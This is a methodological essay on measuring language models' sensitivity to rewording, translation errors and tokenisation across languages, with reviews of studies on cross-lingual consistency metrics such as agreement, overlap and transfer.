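Comparisons between tokenisers need some care because the models were trained on different amounts of text. Each model trained on the same number of tokens, so those whose tokenisers pack more text into each token were trained on more text. The amount ranged from 100 gigabytes for ByT5 to 477 for XGLM. When Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on identical text, the average loss hardly changed, which suggests that the amount of text did not cause the differences between tokenisers.

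Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation for the differences between models. Averaged over every kind of alteration, the model with TokenMonster's tokeniser lost 17%, and the other 13 lost between 22% and 27%. Most of those 13 are too close together to rank, because three models with the same Llama tokeniser but different random starting values lost 24%, 26% and 27%. The TokenMonster model stands out, but it also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, at 76% against an average of 84%.

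The benchmark also includes some true rewordings, which use equivalent expressions to ask the same question. On these, the models lost an average of 8% of their accuracy in English, 9% in Farsi, 11% in Turkish and 3% in Chinese. With only 40 original questions per language, these differences are too small to show that the models are more sensitive in any one language. The researchers also chose English questions that nearly all the models answered correctly, so some of the English loss may be due to models having answered the original wording correctly by luck.

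Longer or better training seems able to make up for much of a tokeniser's weakness, although Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser matters more for robustness than a model's size or training. Their own model with Qwen 3's tokeniser lost 26% on average, but Qwen3-8B-Base lost only 11%. Their model with Gemma 2's tokeniser also lost 26%, compared with 13% for Gemma 2 9B. These differences are larger than the ten-point range across their 14 tokenisers. The released models were trained for much longer. They are also bigger, but when the researchers increased size alone from one to seven billion parameters, the loss fell only from 26% to 22%.

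### Typing errors in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested more models and languages but did not isolate the tokeniser. They wrote a program that imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. They added these errors to questions in 12 languages, including English, German, Armenian and Tamil, and tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on them. They left the instructions and all numbers intact, so the errors did not change the task or the arithmetic.

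With one error for every ten words, the Qwen models' average accuracy on Belebele fell from over 50% to about 45%. With seven errors for every ten words, their accuracy on maths problems fell from around 40% to around 27%. Errors had much less effect on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, perhaps because a model can often do this without processing every word correctly.

Zhao and colleagues found that models were generally more robust in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. Models also handled errors better when translating from English than into it. The errors were in the source text, so this suggests that models handle errors better in English than in other languages.

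The study cannot show how much of this comes from tokenisation. A typing error changes the text as well as how it is split, and can remove information that no tokeniser could restore. Training data also contains more misspelt English than misspelt Armenian, which would help models with English errors however the tokeniser split the words.

The errors were also more realistic in some languages than in others. People who judged 15 altered sentences found an average of 10 natural in English but only about 6 in Arabic and Tamil. In Arabic, the program did no better than one that ignored the keyboard. Zhao and colleagues found that models handle keyboard-based errors better than random ones, possibly because similar mistakes occur in their training text. Less realistic errors could therefore make Arabic and Tamil look more fragile than they are.

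## Separating wording, translation and tokenisation effects

A new wording or translation, like a typing error, changes both the text and its token split. Replacing *alimento* with *comida* in the plant question changes the meaning, phrasing and tokens, and any of these could cause a different answer. To separate these effects, an evaluator has to vary wording, translation and token split independently on the same questions.

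### A crossed experiment

In a crossed experiment, every version of one factor appears with every version of the others. Suppose an evaluator has 300 English questions and writes four wordings of each. Two people and a machine translation system separately translate all the wordings into Spanish, which gives 12 Spanish texts per question. The model receives each text with its default token split, with a random split that has about as many tokens, and with a random split that has about twice as many. Running every prompt three times gives 300 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 32,400 answers for one model in one language.

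Spanish readers should mark the translation errors before anyone sees the answers, and check that the four wordings remain distinct after translation. Testing token splits requires a model that accepts tokens directly, which in practice means an open model. For a comparison with English, back-translations can replace translations.

Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. The analysis divides each result into

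Y = μ + Q + W + T + S + QW + QT + QS + WT + WS + TS + QTS + H + R

Here μ is the overall accuracy, and Q, W, T and S are the effects of the question, wording, translation and split. Letters written together stand for an interaction, the extra effect of a combination beyond what its parts produce separately. QT, for example, is large if one translator spoils question 12 and another spoils question 80. H collects the remaining interactions, and R is the variation between runs. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

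Var(Y) = σ²(Q) + σ²(W) + σ²(T) + σ²(S) + σ²(QW) + σ²(QT) + σ²(QS) + σ²(WT) + σ²(WS) + σ²(TS) + σ²(QTS) + σ²(H) + σ²(R)

This model adapts one from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), which covers questions, prompts, temperature settings and models but not languages. Messing's model includes interactions between at most two factors. A multilingual version also needs the three-way interaction QTS, because translation errors and words split into many tokens occur in particular questions.

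W corresponds to spread, and QW to flip rate. If a wording makes every question a little easier, W is large and the spread grows. If it makes some questions easier and as many others harder, QW is large, and answers flip while the average stays the same.

A share of variance means little unless the evaluator says what is varying. In Messing's test on MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompts, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average. Yet Messing cites *Brittlebench* (2026) as finding that harmless changes to the input explain nearly half of the variance in performance. Both results can be right, because *Brittlebench* counts differences in how a prompt affects individual questions as part of the prompt effect, and these differences largely cancel out in an average over many questions. *Brittlebench* also treats its prompt component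 as an upper bound, because without repeated runs some of the variation between prompts may be chance.

### Comparisons that identify each effect

| Effect | What the evaluator compares | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Two runs of one prompt | The whole prompt |
| Wording | Two error-free wordings from one translator | Question, language and translator |
| Translator | Two translations of one English wording | Question, language and English wording |
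| Translation error | A faulty text and its corrected version | Everything outside the error |
| Token split | Two splits of one text | The whole text |
| Tokeniser | Two models that differ only in their tokenisers | The text and the training method |

Changing the token split, as Ghosh and Jyothi did, is the only one of these changes that keeps the prompt's text the same. A new wording or translation also changes the tokens, so its measured effect includes any effect of the new tokens. Users experience the combined effect, but an evaluator who wants to know how much of it comes from the tokens can compare pairs of wordings that have equal token counts with pairs that have very different ones.

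Random splits have a different limitation, which is that the model is unfamiliar with them. The 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with different tokenisers avoid this problem. Testing these models on several wordings and translations of the same questions would separate the three factors more cleanly, though only for models of about one billion parameters.

Tests of fragmentation should also compare texts or tokenisers within a language, because a correlation across all languages mixes the effect of fragmentation with differences between the languages themselves. *TokEval* (2026) measured how well models predict text in 31 languages, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Within a language, an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation was associated with a rise of 0.018 bits per byte. Accuracy on a grammar test was only 0.4 points lower, with a standard error of 0.2,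 so worse prediction did not clearly mean worse answers.

### One machine translation per language

Most translated benchmarks have a single Spanish text for each English question. The Spanish score then combines the effects of the language, the translator's choices, translation errors and the way the tokeniser splits the text. The difference between the English and Spanish scores is not enough to work out the size of each effect or how the effects interact. With only one translation, researchers could still isolate the effect of tokenisation by splitting the same text in other ways, and the effect of wording by paraphrasing it in Spanish, but they could not separate the effect of the language from that of the translation.

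A larger benchmark does not solve this. With N questions, V wordings and K translations, and leaving out splits, the variance of the average score is approximately

σ²(Q)/N + σ²(W)/V + σ²(T)/K + σ²(QW)/(NV) + σ²(QT)/(NK) + σ²(WT)/(VK) + …

Only increasing K, the number of independent translations, reduces the σ²(T) term. If the choice of translator typically shifts the average score by two points, using a single translation leaves that uncertainty unchanged whether the benchmark has 200 questions or 20,000. Four independent translations would halve it to one point, though any mistakes that all four share would remain.

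*Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to translate eight English benchmarks into Bengali. Ten open models averaged 79% in English and 63% in Bengali when another model judged their answers. On MMLU, the gap was about 21 points and varied little between models, which Bhowmik and colleagues take as a sign that it comes from the language pair. But a faulty translation given to every model could produce the same pattern.

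The ten models use only four vocabularies, so some comparisons hold the translation and the token split constant. Llama models with the same tokeniser had a gap of 30 points at three billion parameters and about 10 at 70 billion. That reduction must come from the models, but the larger ones may know more Bengali or may cope better with faulty and finely split text. An average Bengali word takes 7.9 tokens with Llama 3's tokeniser and 4.0 with Mistral Small's, yet Mistral Small's gap was 12.5 points, slightly larger than that of the 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Mistral Small is a smaller model than those Llamas, so this doesn't show that fragmentation is harmless. The correlation between fragmentation and scores was weak (−0.23), and Bhowmik and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other.

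Adding more languages may not help either, because fragmentation and translation quality can vary together. *No Text Needed* (2025) uses the number of target tokens per source word, along with facts about each language, to predict machine translation quality. If languages with high fragmentation also tend to have worse translations, the harm seen in a comparison between languages could be attributed to either.

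### An invented example of compounding

In the following invented example of compounding, an evaluator measures how often answers flip between two wordings in four conditions.

| | Low fragmentation | High fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | 4% | 7% |
| Translation error | 9% | 18% |

A translation error alone adds five points to the flip rate, and high fragmentation alone adds three. Without compounding, a text with both problems should have a flip rate of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12%. The observed rate is 18%, so compounding adds the other six points.

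Because the problems compound, the share of the effect due to each also depends on which is addressed first. Starting from 18%, correcting the translation first removes 11 percentage points and reducing fragmentation then removes three. In the opposite order, reducing fragmentation removes nine points and correcting the translation removes five.

Whether the two problems compound can also depend on the scale. If their effects add in percentage points, the two together should give a flip rate of 12%. Logistic regression instead assumes that effects multiply the odds, which gives about 15%. A flip rate of 14% would therefore count as compounding in percentage points but as the opposite in the regression. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the answers.

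A large σ²(TS) or σ²(QTS) shows that translation and split interact, but not whether their joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The test for compounding is the contrast 18 − 9 − 7 + 4 = 6, with a confidence interval. With 200 separate questions in each condition, the interval would extend about eight points either side of the estimate, so it would include zero. With 1,000 questions in each, it would extend about 3.6 points either side. Using the same questions in all four conditions should narrow it further. Accuracy will probably be lowest where both problems occur, so the evaluator should also report kappa for each condition.

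### How compounding could arise

A mistranslation could introduce a rarer word, which the tokeniser splits into more pieces. This could weaken the model's preference for one answer, so that a small rewording reverses that preference.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gap in log-probability between the model's first and second choices is 2.0, and that a rewording can move it by up to 1.0 in either direction. A translation error reduces the gap by 0.8, and high fragmentation reduces it by 0.7. With either problem alone, the gap stays above 1.0 and no rewording can reverse the answer. With both, it falls to 0.5 and some rewordings can reverse the answer. The effects on the gap are additive, yet flips appear only when the two problems occur together. A translation error can also make flips rarer. If it clearly makes another option correct, the model may choose that option under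 every wording.

The evidence for the first step is incomplete. Peter and colleagues found that translation errors are common, even in human translations such as the German MGSM. But an error need not involve a rare word. In a Danish example from Thellmann and colleagues, "shorter distance" became *kortere tid* (shorter time), which changes the question but uses everyday words. Their professional annotators also corrected each faulty translation, so running a tokeniser on both versions would show whether the faulty ones take more tokens.

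The link between rare words and finer splits is much better supported, because it follows from how byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary. It may matter less in a language that the tokeniser already splits almost into characters, since common words also take many tokens there.

It is less certain whether finer splits weaken the model's preference. Altered splits lower accuracy in many languages, but in the study by Altıntaş and colleagues, the models that split Turkish most finely tended to be less affected by spelling errors. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how finely tokenisers split dates. On a task about how events relate in time, the correlation between this fragmentation and accuracy was −0.58 in Hausa, a low-resource language, but 0.06 in English and 0.08 in Chinese. On another task, it was −0.74 in Hausa, −0.54 in Arabic and −0.15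 in English. Fragmentation may therefore do more harm where the model has learned less of the language. But these are only correlations, and unusual dates could be both harder to reason about and more finely split.

Rewording the answer options can change which one a model chooses. Janeiro and colleagues replaced only the correct option in each ARC-Easy question with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability, and accuracy rose by about 8 points for their one-billion-parameter models. When they replaced only the wrong options in the same way, accuracy fell by about 12 points. Many answers were therefore close enough for wording to decide them, though an ordinary paraphrase would have less effect than one selected for its high probability.

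No known study follows questions through all four steps, and none tests translation errors and tokenisation in combination. Thellmann and colleagues' regression estimates the effect of a translation error but has no term for the tokeniser, and Ghosh and Jyothi varied the tokenisation but not the translation. Researchers have tested parts of the mechanism, but not the claim that the two problems compound.

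### Regressions that include the tokeniser

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes both translation ability and fragmentation in one statistical model. It tested how well each of 21 models translates from English into 12 other languages, then used that ability, fragmentation and other properties of the languages to explain how similar the models' answers are. Fragmentation had no significant effect. This result provides little evidence about compounding, because the study measured models' translation ability rather than errors in their prompts, and similarity between answers rather than sensitivity to wording.

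*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) analysed the accuracy of seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. The analysis included fragmentation and let the effect of each language vary by model and by benchmark, but it had no measure of translation quality. If one benchmark has a poor Swahili translation, the resulting loss of accuracy is counted in the interaction between benchmark and language, along with everything else that makes that benchmark unusually hard in Swahili. Adding an error count for each translation would be a modest extension of this design and would allow a first estimate of whether translation errors reduce accuracy more where fragmentation is high.

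### Political questions in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues came closer to a crossed experiment with their political questionnaire, because they varied the translation and the wording as well as the language. The broad differences between languages remained after both changes. Before looking at any answers, they had also marked ten of the 62 Spanish items as differing in meaning from the English. Those items contributed 17% of the total difference between English and Spanish answers on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, not much more than their 16% share of the questionnaire.

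DeepL produced the paraphrases by translating each language's official text into German and back. The table shows how closely the models' average answers to the official items matched their answers to other versions of the same items.

| Comparison with the official version | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (correlation) | 0.920 | 0.927 | 0.944 |
| New translation (correlation) | – | 0.946 | 0.944 |

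The models were thus about as consistent under rewording in Spanish and French as in English, even though the Spanish paraphrases kept slightly fewer of the original words than the English ones. Correlations can stay high when many answers shift in the same direction, though, and some positions moved considerably. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 was 2.1 units further right in Spanish than in English with the official texts, but the difference disappeared with the paraphrases. The number of models clearly further left in Spanish than in English rose from one (Mistral Large) with the official texts to four of the five with the paraphrases.

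Much of this change probably came from the English paraphrases, which moved four models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 units. The French–English differences and most of the Spanish–English differences shifted left together. An evaluator who treats the English version as a fixed reference could therefore mistake sensitivity to English wording for an effect of Spanish. The official and paraphrased versions were run in separate sessions, so some of the movement may have other causes.

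The design cannot fully separate wording from translation, because translating a text into German and back can introduce translation errors as well as new phrasing. It includes paraphrases of the official texts but not of the new translations, so it cannot be used to estimate how wording and translation interact. It also does not vary the token split.

### Survey questions with human translations

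In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) avoided machine translation by using the Multilingual European Value Survey, a set of real survey questions that people had translated into eight languages. They asked models how far they agreed with 24 statements, using every combination of the eight languages, the 120 possible orders of the five answers, two kinds of option symbol (letters or numbers) and three ways of ending the prompt, which gave 5,760 prompts per statement.

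They measured each factor by its mutual information with the answer,

I(R; X) = H(R) − H(R | X)

where H(R) is the uncertainty about the answer R in bits, and H(R | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the factor X is known. If a model always agreed with a statement in four languages and always disagreed in the other four, its answers would have one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the language would remove all of it. The table gives the range over the seven most consistent models, with answers grouped into agree, neutral and disagree.

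| Factor | Versions | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 0.19–0.35 |
| Answer order | 120 | 0.21–0.26 |
| End of the prompt | 3 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Option symbol | 2 | 0.01–0.02 |

Labat and colleagues conclude that language is the most informative factor, but this depends on adjusting for the number of versions of each factor. Without the adjustment, answer order scores higher than language in four of the seven models. The unadjusted scores are biased towards order because it has 120 versions, which leaves fewer responses per version and can make it look informative by chance. With or without the adjustment, changing the answer order matters about as much as changing the language.

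The end of the prompt is the factor most closely connected to tokenisation, because a final space can change which tokens are probable next. The small effect of this factor shows only that the prompt's ending mattered little. Each language has just one translation, so the measured effect of language includes the translators' choices, although human translation makes serious errors less likely. The study also did not test paraphrases.

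### ParaEval and back-translated English

Janeiro and colleagues removed the differences between their English and Spanish models one at a time. The table shows the accuracy of the one-billion-parameter models on ARC-Easy, scored by log-likelihood per character. (Published gaps can differ from the rounded scores by 0.1.)

| Set-up | English | Spanish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tokeniser, different training texts | 67.6 | 53.3 | 14.3 |
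| Tokeniser built for Spanish | 67.6 | 55.8 | 11.8 |
| Same training text, translated for the Spanish model | 66.6 | 60.7 | 5.9 |
| Spanish labels in the Spanish prompt | 66.6 | 62.8 | 3.9 |
| Five example questions added | 72.4 | 68.2 | 4.3 |
| Several phrasings of each option (ParaEval) | 67.9 | 65.4 | 2.5 |

Matching the training text made the largest difference, and changing the tokeniser made a smaller one. On HellaSwag, however, the Spanish tokeniser alone reduced the gap from 5.0 points to 1.1. Only part of this reduction can be attributed to less fragmentation, because each model trained on a fixed number of tokens and the Spanish model's longer tokens meant it trained on at least a third more text. Each step's contribution could also depend on the order of the steps, as in the invented example.

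The last row uses ParaEval, a scoring method that gives every option up to five paraphrases and keeps the highest log-likelihood among them:

score(a) = max log P(aⱼ | q), over all phrasings aⱼ of option a

ParaEval rephrases the answer options to credit a model that knows the answer but would have phrased it differently. To check that wording alone can matter, the researchers trained another English model on English text translated into Spanish and back. On the original English questions, scored by raw log-likelihood, this model trailed the ordinary English model by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy and 4.4 on HellaSwag. The Spanish model's deficits were 2.3 and 0.8 points. With ParaEval, the back-translated model trailed by only 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and led by 1.3 on HellaSwag. Translating the text twice may also have lost some information, but rephrasing the options would not restore knowledge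 the model lacked.

Back-translating the questions instead of the training text had a smaller effect. English models with one to eight billion parameters lost 1.5 to 3.7 points on HellaSwag and 0.4 to 1.3 on ARC-Easy. They gained 0.5 to 1.3 points on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

ParaEval also allows a rare comparison of sensitivity between models with matched tokenisers and training text. On ARC-Easy, it changed whether the answer was correct for 251 questions in English and 250 in Spanish, about a tenth of the test in each language. In English, 149 correct answers became wrong and 102 wrong answers became correct, while the changes in Spanish were almost evenly split. The gap between the two languages' scores therefore shrank partly because the English score fell.

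Equal numbers of changed answers do not prove that the two models are equally robust. When Janeiro and colleagues averaged the log-likelihoods of all the phrasings instead of keeping the highest, the English model's lead on ARC-Easy grew from 2.3 points under standard scoring to 4.8. On HellaSwag it shrank from 0.8 to 0.2. Averaging rewards a model for handling every phrasing well, so the ARC-Easy result may mean that the Spanish model handled fewer of them well. It may also mean that some of the Spanish paraphrases, which a language model wrote, were longer or less natural than the English ones.

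## Testing whether an answer stays the same across languages

A model can give consistent answers when a question is reworded within English or within Spanish, yet answer differently across the two languages. Researchers can measure cross-lingual consistency in several ways, but each can hide a difference that matters. Accuracy complicates all of these measures, because a model that is always right in both languages is necessarily consistent.

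### Agreement, ranking and overlap

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of questions that get the same answer in both languages. It works with any model and needs no answer key. But a model can score 100% by making the same mistakes in every language or by always choosing option A. The result also depends on how many languages the evaluator compares at once. Suppose a model has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question and gives it 90% of the time, independently in each language. Its answers then match on 82% of questions across any two languages, but on only 66% across four.

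Ranking similarity takes account of how the model orders all the options. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, ranked the options of each question by the probability that the model gave to their letters. They joined the ranks for all questions in a language l into one list, k(l), and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the lists for two languages:

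consistency(l₁, l₂) = ρ(k(l₁), k(l₂))

With four options per question, ranking similarity is the average over questions of 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the difference between an option's ranks in the two languages. Suppose the model's English ranking for the plant question is light, salt, sand, smoke. A Spanish ranking of light, smoke, sand, salt gives a similarity of only 0.2, although the model chooses "light" both times. A Spanish ranking of salt, light, sand, smoke gives 0.8, although the answer has changed. Ranking similarity therefore detects shifts in preference that exact agreement misses, but it can remain high when the chosen answer changes, which is the only change a user would notice. It also requires the probabilities of the options, which many commercial systems do not provide.

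Overlap considers only correct answers. If F₁ and F₂ are the sets of questions that the model answers correctly in each language, then

overlap = |F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁ ∪ F₂|

which is the number of questions right in both languages divided by the number right in either. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in English and 60 in Bengali. The table shows what these accuracies allow.

| | Fewest shared successes | Independent successes | Most shared successes |
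|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 50 | 54 | 60 |
| Right in either language | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Overlap | 50% | 56% | 67% |
| English successes repeated in Bengali | 56% | 60% | 67% |
| Bengali successes repeated in English | 83% | 90% | 100% |

An overlap of 67% is the highest this model can reach at its current accuracies. A model that is 95% accurate in both languages cannot score below 90%, even if its mistakes never coincide. A comparison of the two models' overlaps would therefore mostly reflect the difference in their accuracies.

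The last two rows show a measure that Lim and colleagues call positive transfer, the share of correct answers in one language that are also correct in another. If success in one language were independent of success in another, the share of English successes repeated in Bengali would equal the Bengali accuracy, and transfer averaged over all pairs of languages would equal average accuracy. For Qwen 2.5 3B, an open model from 2024, transfer was 60% and accuracy 52% on Belebele's reading questions in 122 languages. On exam questions in 15 languages, transfer was 66% and accuracy 48%. The model's successes therefore coincide more than chance would predict, though part of the reason must be that some questions are easy in every language.

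### Separating consistency from accuracy

If a new way of prompting makes a model more accurate, its answers will also agree more often across languages. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, devised a test of whether consistency has improved by more than this. They take pairs of answers to the same question in two languages and sort them into three groups, according to whether both answers, one answer or neither is right. They then calculate how often the new method's answers would agree if the rate of agreement within each group had not changed:

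expected agreement = Σₛ P(agree | s, old method) × P(s | new method)

where s runs over the three groups. Here is an invented example.

| Correct answers in the pair | Share of pairs, old method | Agreement, old method | Share of pairs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| One | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Neither | 30% | 30% | 20% |

With the old method, 40 + 0 + 9 = 49% of pairs agree. With the new one, the expected figure is 60 + 0 + 6 = 66%. If 72% actually agree, higher accuracy cannot explain the last six points.

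Diskind and colleagues applied the test to about 18,000 factual queries in 13 languages. When the model simply answered in the language of the question, 49.8% of pairs agreed. The table compares three other prompting methods with that baseline.

| Prompting method | Expected agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the question's language | 56.8% | 58.5% |
| Reason in a language that the model chooses | 66.4% | 70.8% |
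| Reason separately in 13 languages and combine the answers | 68.1% | 74.1% |

Combining 13 languages raised agreement by 24.3 points, and higher accuracy explains 18.3 of them. Diskind and colleagues describe the other six points as an intrinsic gain in consistency, but users may not want it. Two right answers to a factual question should nearly always agree, and a right answer should nearly always differ from a wrong one, so most of those six points must come from pairs in which both answers are wrong. This means the model is repeating the same mistake in more languages. A vote among the same 13 languages, whatever the language of the question, could easily have this effect.

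Some of the extra agreement could also come from the language models that judged the answers, although Diskind and colleagues checked 100 judgements of correctness by hand and found no errors. The differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the tests, as described, do not account for the way a single fact can contribute dozens of language pairs.

The test compares two prompting methods, so it cannot show whether a single model is consistent enough. An evaluator could use the same calculation to compare two models or two language pairs. Reporting agreement separately for pairs of answers that are both wrong would also help, because it shows how far a model's mistakes depend on the language.

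### Facts

Facts such as Paris being the capital of France are the same in every language, so a model's answers about them should be too. In Diskind and colleagues' baseline, the answers in about half of the pairs disagreed, even though the researchers chose facts that appear in the Wikipedia of every language tested.

In *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested the harder case of facts that are well documented in only one language. They wrote 384 questions from articles that exist in just one of 12 Wikipedias and translated each question into the other 11 languages. For example, a model that learned from German text who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German would have to retrieve the name when the question is in Korean.

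The main score, overall success, is the share of cases the model answers correctly both in the source language (German, in this example) and in the language of the question. The transfer score is the same share, counted only over facts that the model gets right in the source language. Dividing overall success by transfer gives the accuracy in the source language, which is the first column of the table.

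| Model | Right in the source language | Overall success | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 2.8% | 23.5% |

The smaller models fail mainly because they do not know the facts in any language, which a consistency score alone would not show. The transfer scores may also be slightly too high. Goldman and colleagues evaluated 4,608 cases, which include each question in its own source language, where a known fact passes automatically. If the averages include these source-language cases, transfer to other languages is about 62% for Gemini and about 17% for Qwen.

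Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian. Those extremes rest on at most 28 and 16 questions respectively, so they are less clear than the broader pattern that facts transferred more easily between languages that share a script. Transfer between Indonesian and the European languages was about as high as transfer among the European languages, even though Indonesian is unrelated to them. Transfer also depended on direction, averaging 78.6% from Hindi and 59.6% into it.

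A model that fails to transfer a fact between languages can sometimes still retrieve it. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62% to 70%. With the title of the Wikipedia article, it reached 76%. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a missing Wikipedia article only roughly indicates that a fact is rare in a language.

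In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) looked more closely at script and language family. They took English sentences from MLAMA, such as "Paris is the capital of", and replaced only the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages. They then compared the model's most likely next words. Consistency was lower for languages that do not use the Latin script, are not Indo-European or come from outside Europe. Script mattered most in two of the three types of model tested, including the type behind current chatbots.

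Many languages fall on the same side of all three divisions. Thai, for example, has its own script, is not Indo-European and comes from outside Europe. Comparing groups one division at a time therefore cannot fully separate the effects of script, language family and region. Rewriting names in another script failed to improve consistency, which suggests that a shared script is not enough by itself.

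Tokenisation may play a small part. XLM-V, an older model with a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens, was slightly more consistent than the similar XLM-R, which has 250,000. A larger vocabulary can keep a name such as "Tokyo" as a single token, which may help the model match it to the same name in another language. However, these were small or old models, and the sentences mixed two languages rather than being fully translated.

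### Votes in four national languages

Switzerland publishes official referendum booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so evaluators do not need to translate them. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine models the official summaries of 48 proposals from March 2021 to March 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. The table shows how often eight of the models voted the same way in every language, and how often they voted yes.

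| Model | Same vote in every language | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
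| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Qwen and Grok are equally consistent across languages, but Grok's consistency is much less impressive because Grok rejected almost everything. A model with Grok's yes rates that voted independently in each language would still give four identical votes about 61% of the time, compared with about 12% for a model with Qwen's rates. Correcting for chance agreement, in a similar way to the kappa used for rewording, gives Qwen 0.81 and Grok 0.57.

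Refusals also need attention, because Barmettler left them out of the consistency figures. A vote therefore counts as consistent if all the remaining answers agree. Mistral refused to answer 42% of the Romansh prompts, so at most 28 of the 48 proposals had a usable answer in all four languages. Its 82% yes rate in Romansh is also based on only about 28 answers, and would fall to roughly 48% if refusals counted as no.

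The ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is missing from the table because it refused 98% of the German prompts. It refused 54% of the Romansh prompts and 13% of the German prompts that contained the full booklet, so a user's chance of getting an answer depended on both the language and the amount of context. Evaluators should report refusals alongside consistency, and perhaps calculate a second consistency figure that counts a refusal as a different answer.

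GPT-5.4's near-perfect consistency may come partly from memorisation. Its German answers matched the Swiss public's vote on 97.9% of proposals, and a model that had memorised the results would give the same answer in every language. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the public for proposals that came after a model's release. But the detailed figures are for Command A and Llama, with only eight later proposals each, so they are weak evidence about GPT-5.4.

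The title and date of each proposal also stayed in German in all four conditions. This shared text could have made the answers more alike than they would be for someone writing entirely in French. Each model received each prompt once, with greedy decoding, so the votes may be less stable in ordinary use.

### Labels when only the instruction changes

In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) changed only the language of the instruction and kept the text to be classified in its original language. Six models classified Russian and Ukrainian Telegram posts by whether they mentioned human rights violations, and English news reports by whether they described attacks on human rights defenders. Professional translators prepared the instructions, and native speakers checked them. The instruction languages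 included Lingala and Burmese, which have little training text.

The table shows each model's average F1 and how much it varied between instruction languages.

| Model | Average F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.15 |

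Nemkova and colleagues conclude that stability comes from alignment (training to follow instructions and human preferences) rather than scale. Their design cannot support this, because they describe all six models as instruction-tuned and the two unstable ones are small open models with seven and eight billion parameters. Size could explain the result just as well. A fairer test would compare models of several sizes from one family, with and without alignment training.

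Another measure uses statistical tests to count the languages in which a model's labels did not differ significantly from those it gave with English instructions. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral 7B both score zero, although Mistral's F1 varied about five times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. With around a thousand texts, even a small shift can be significant, so this measure shows whether a difference is likely to be real but not how large it is.

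### Open answers

Exact agreement is no use for a question such as "What are Mendel's laws of inheritance?", because two good answers can include different details. For such questions, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, translate each answer into English and compare it with the model's own English answer. A language model splits one answer into separate claims and checks whether the other answer supports them, then repeats the check with the answers swapped.

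Suppose the English answer contains ten claims and the Hindi answer contains four. If the English answer supports three of the four Hindi claims, that score is 0.75. If the Hindi answer supports three of the ten English claims, that score is 0.30, and the harmonic mean of the two is 0.43. Checking only the Hindi claims against the English answer would reward a short, vague Hindi answer. In Gupta and colleagues' example, Llama 3 8B explained Mendel's laws in 365 words in English. Its Hindi answer was 85 words long when translated, left out information and contained errors.

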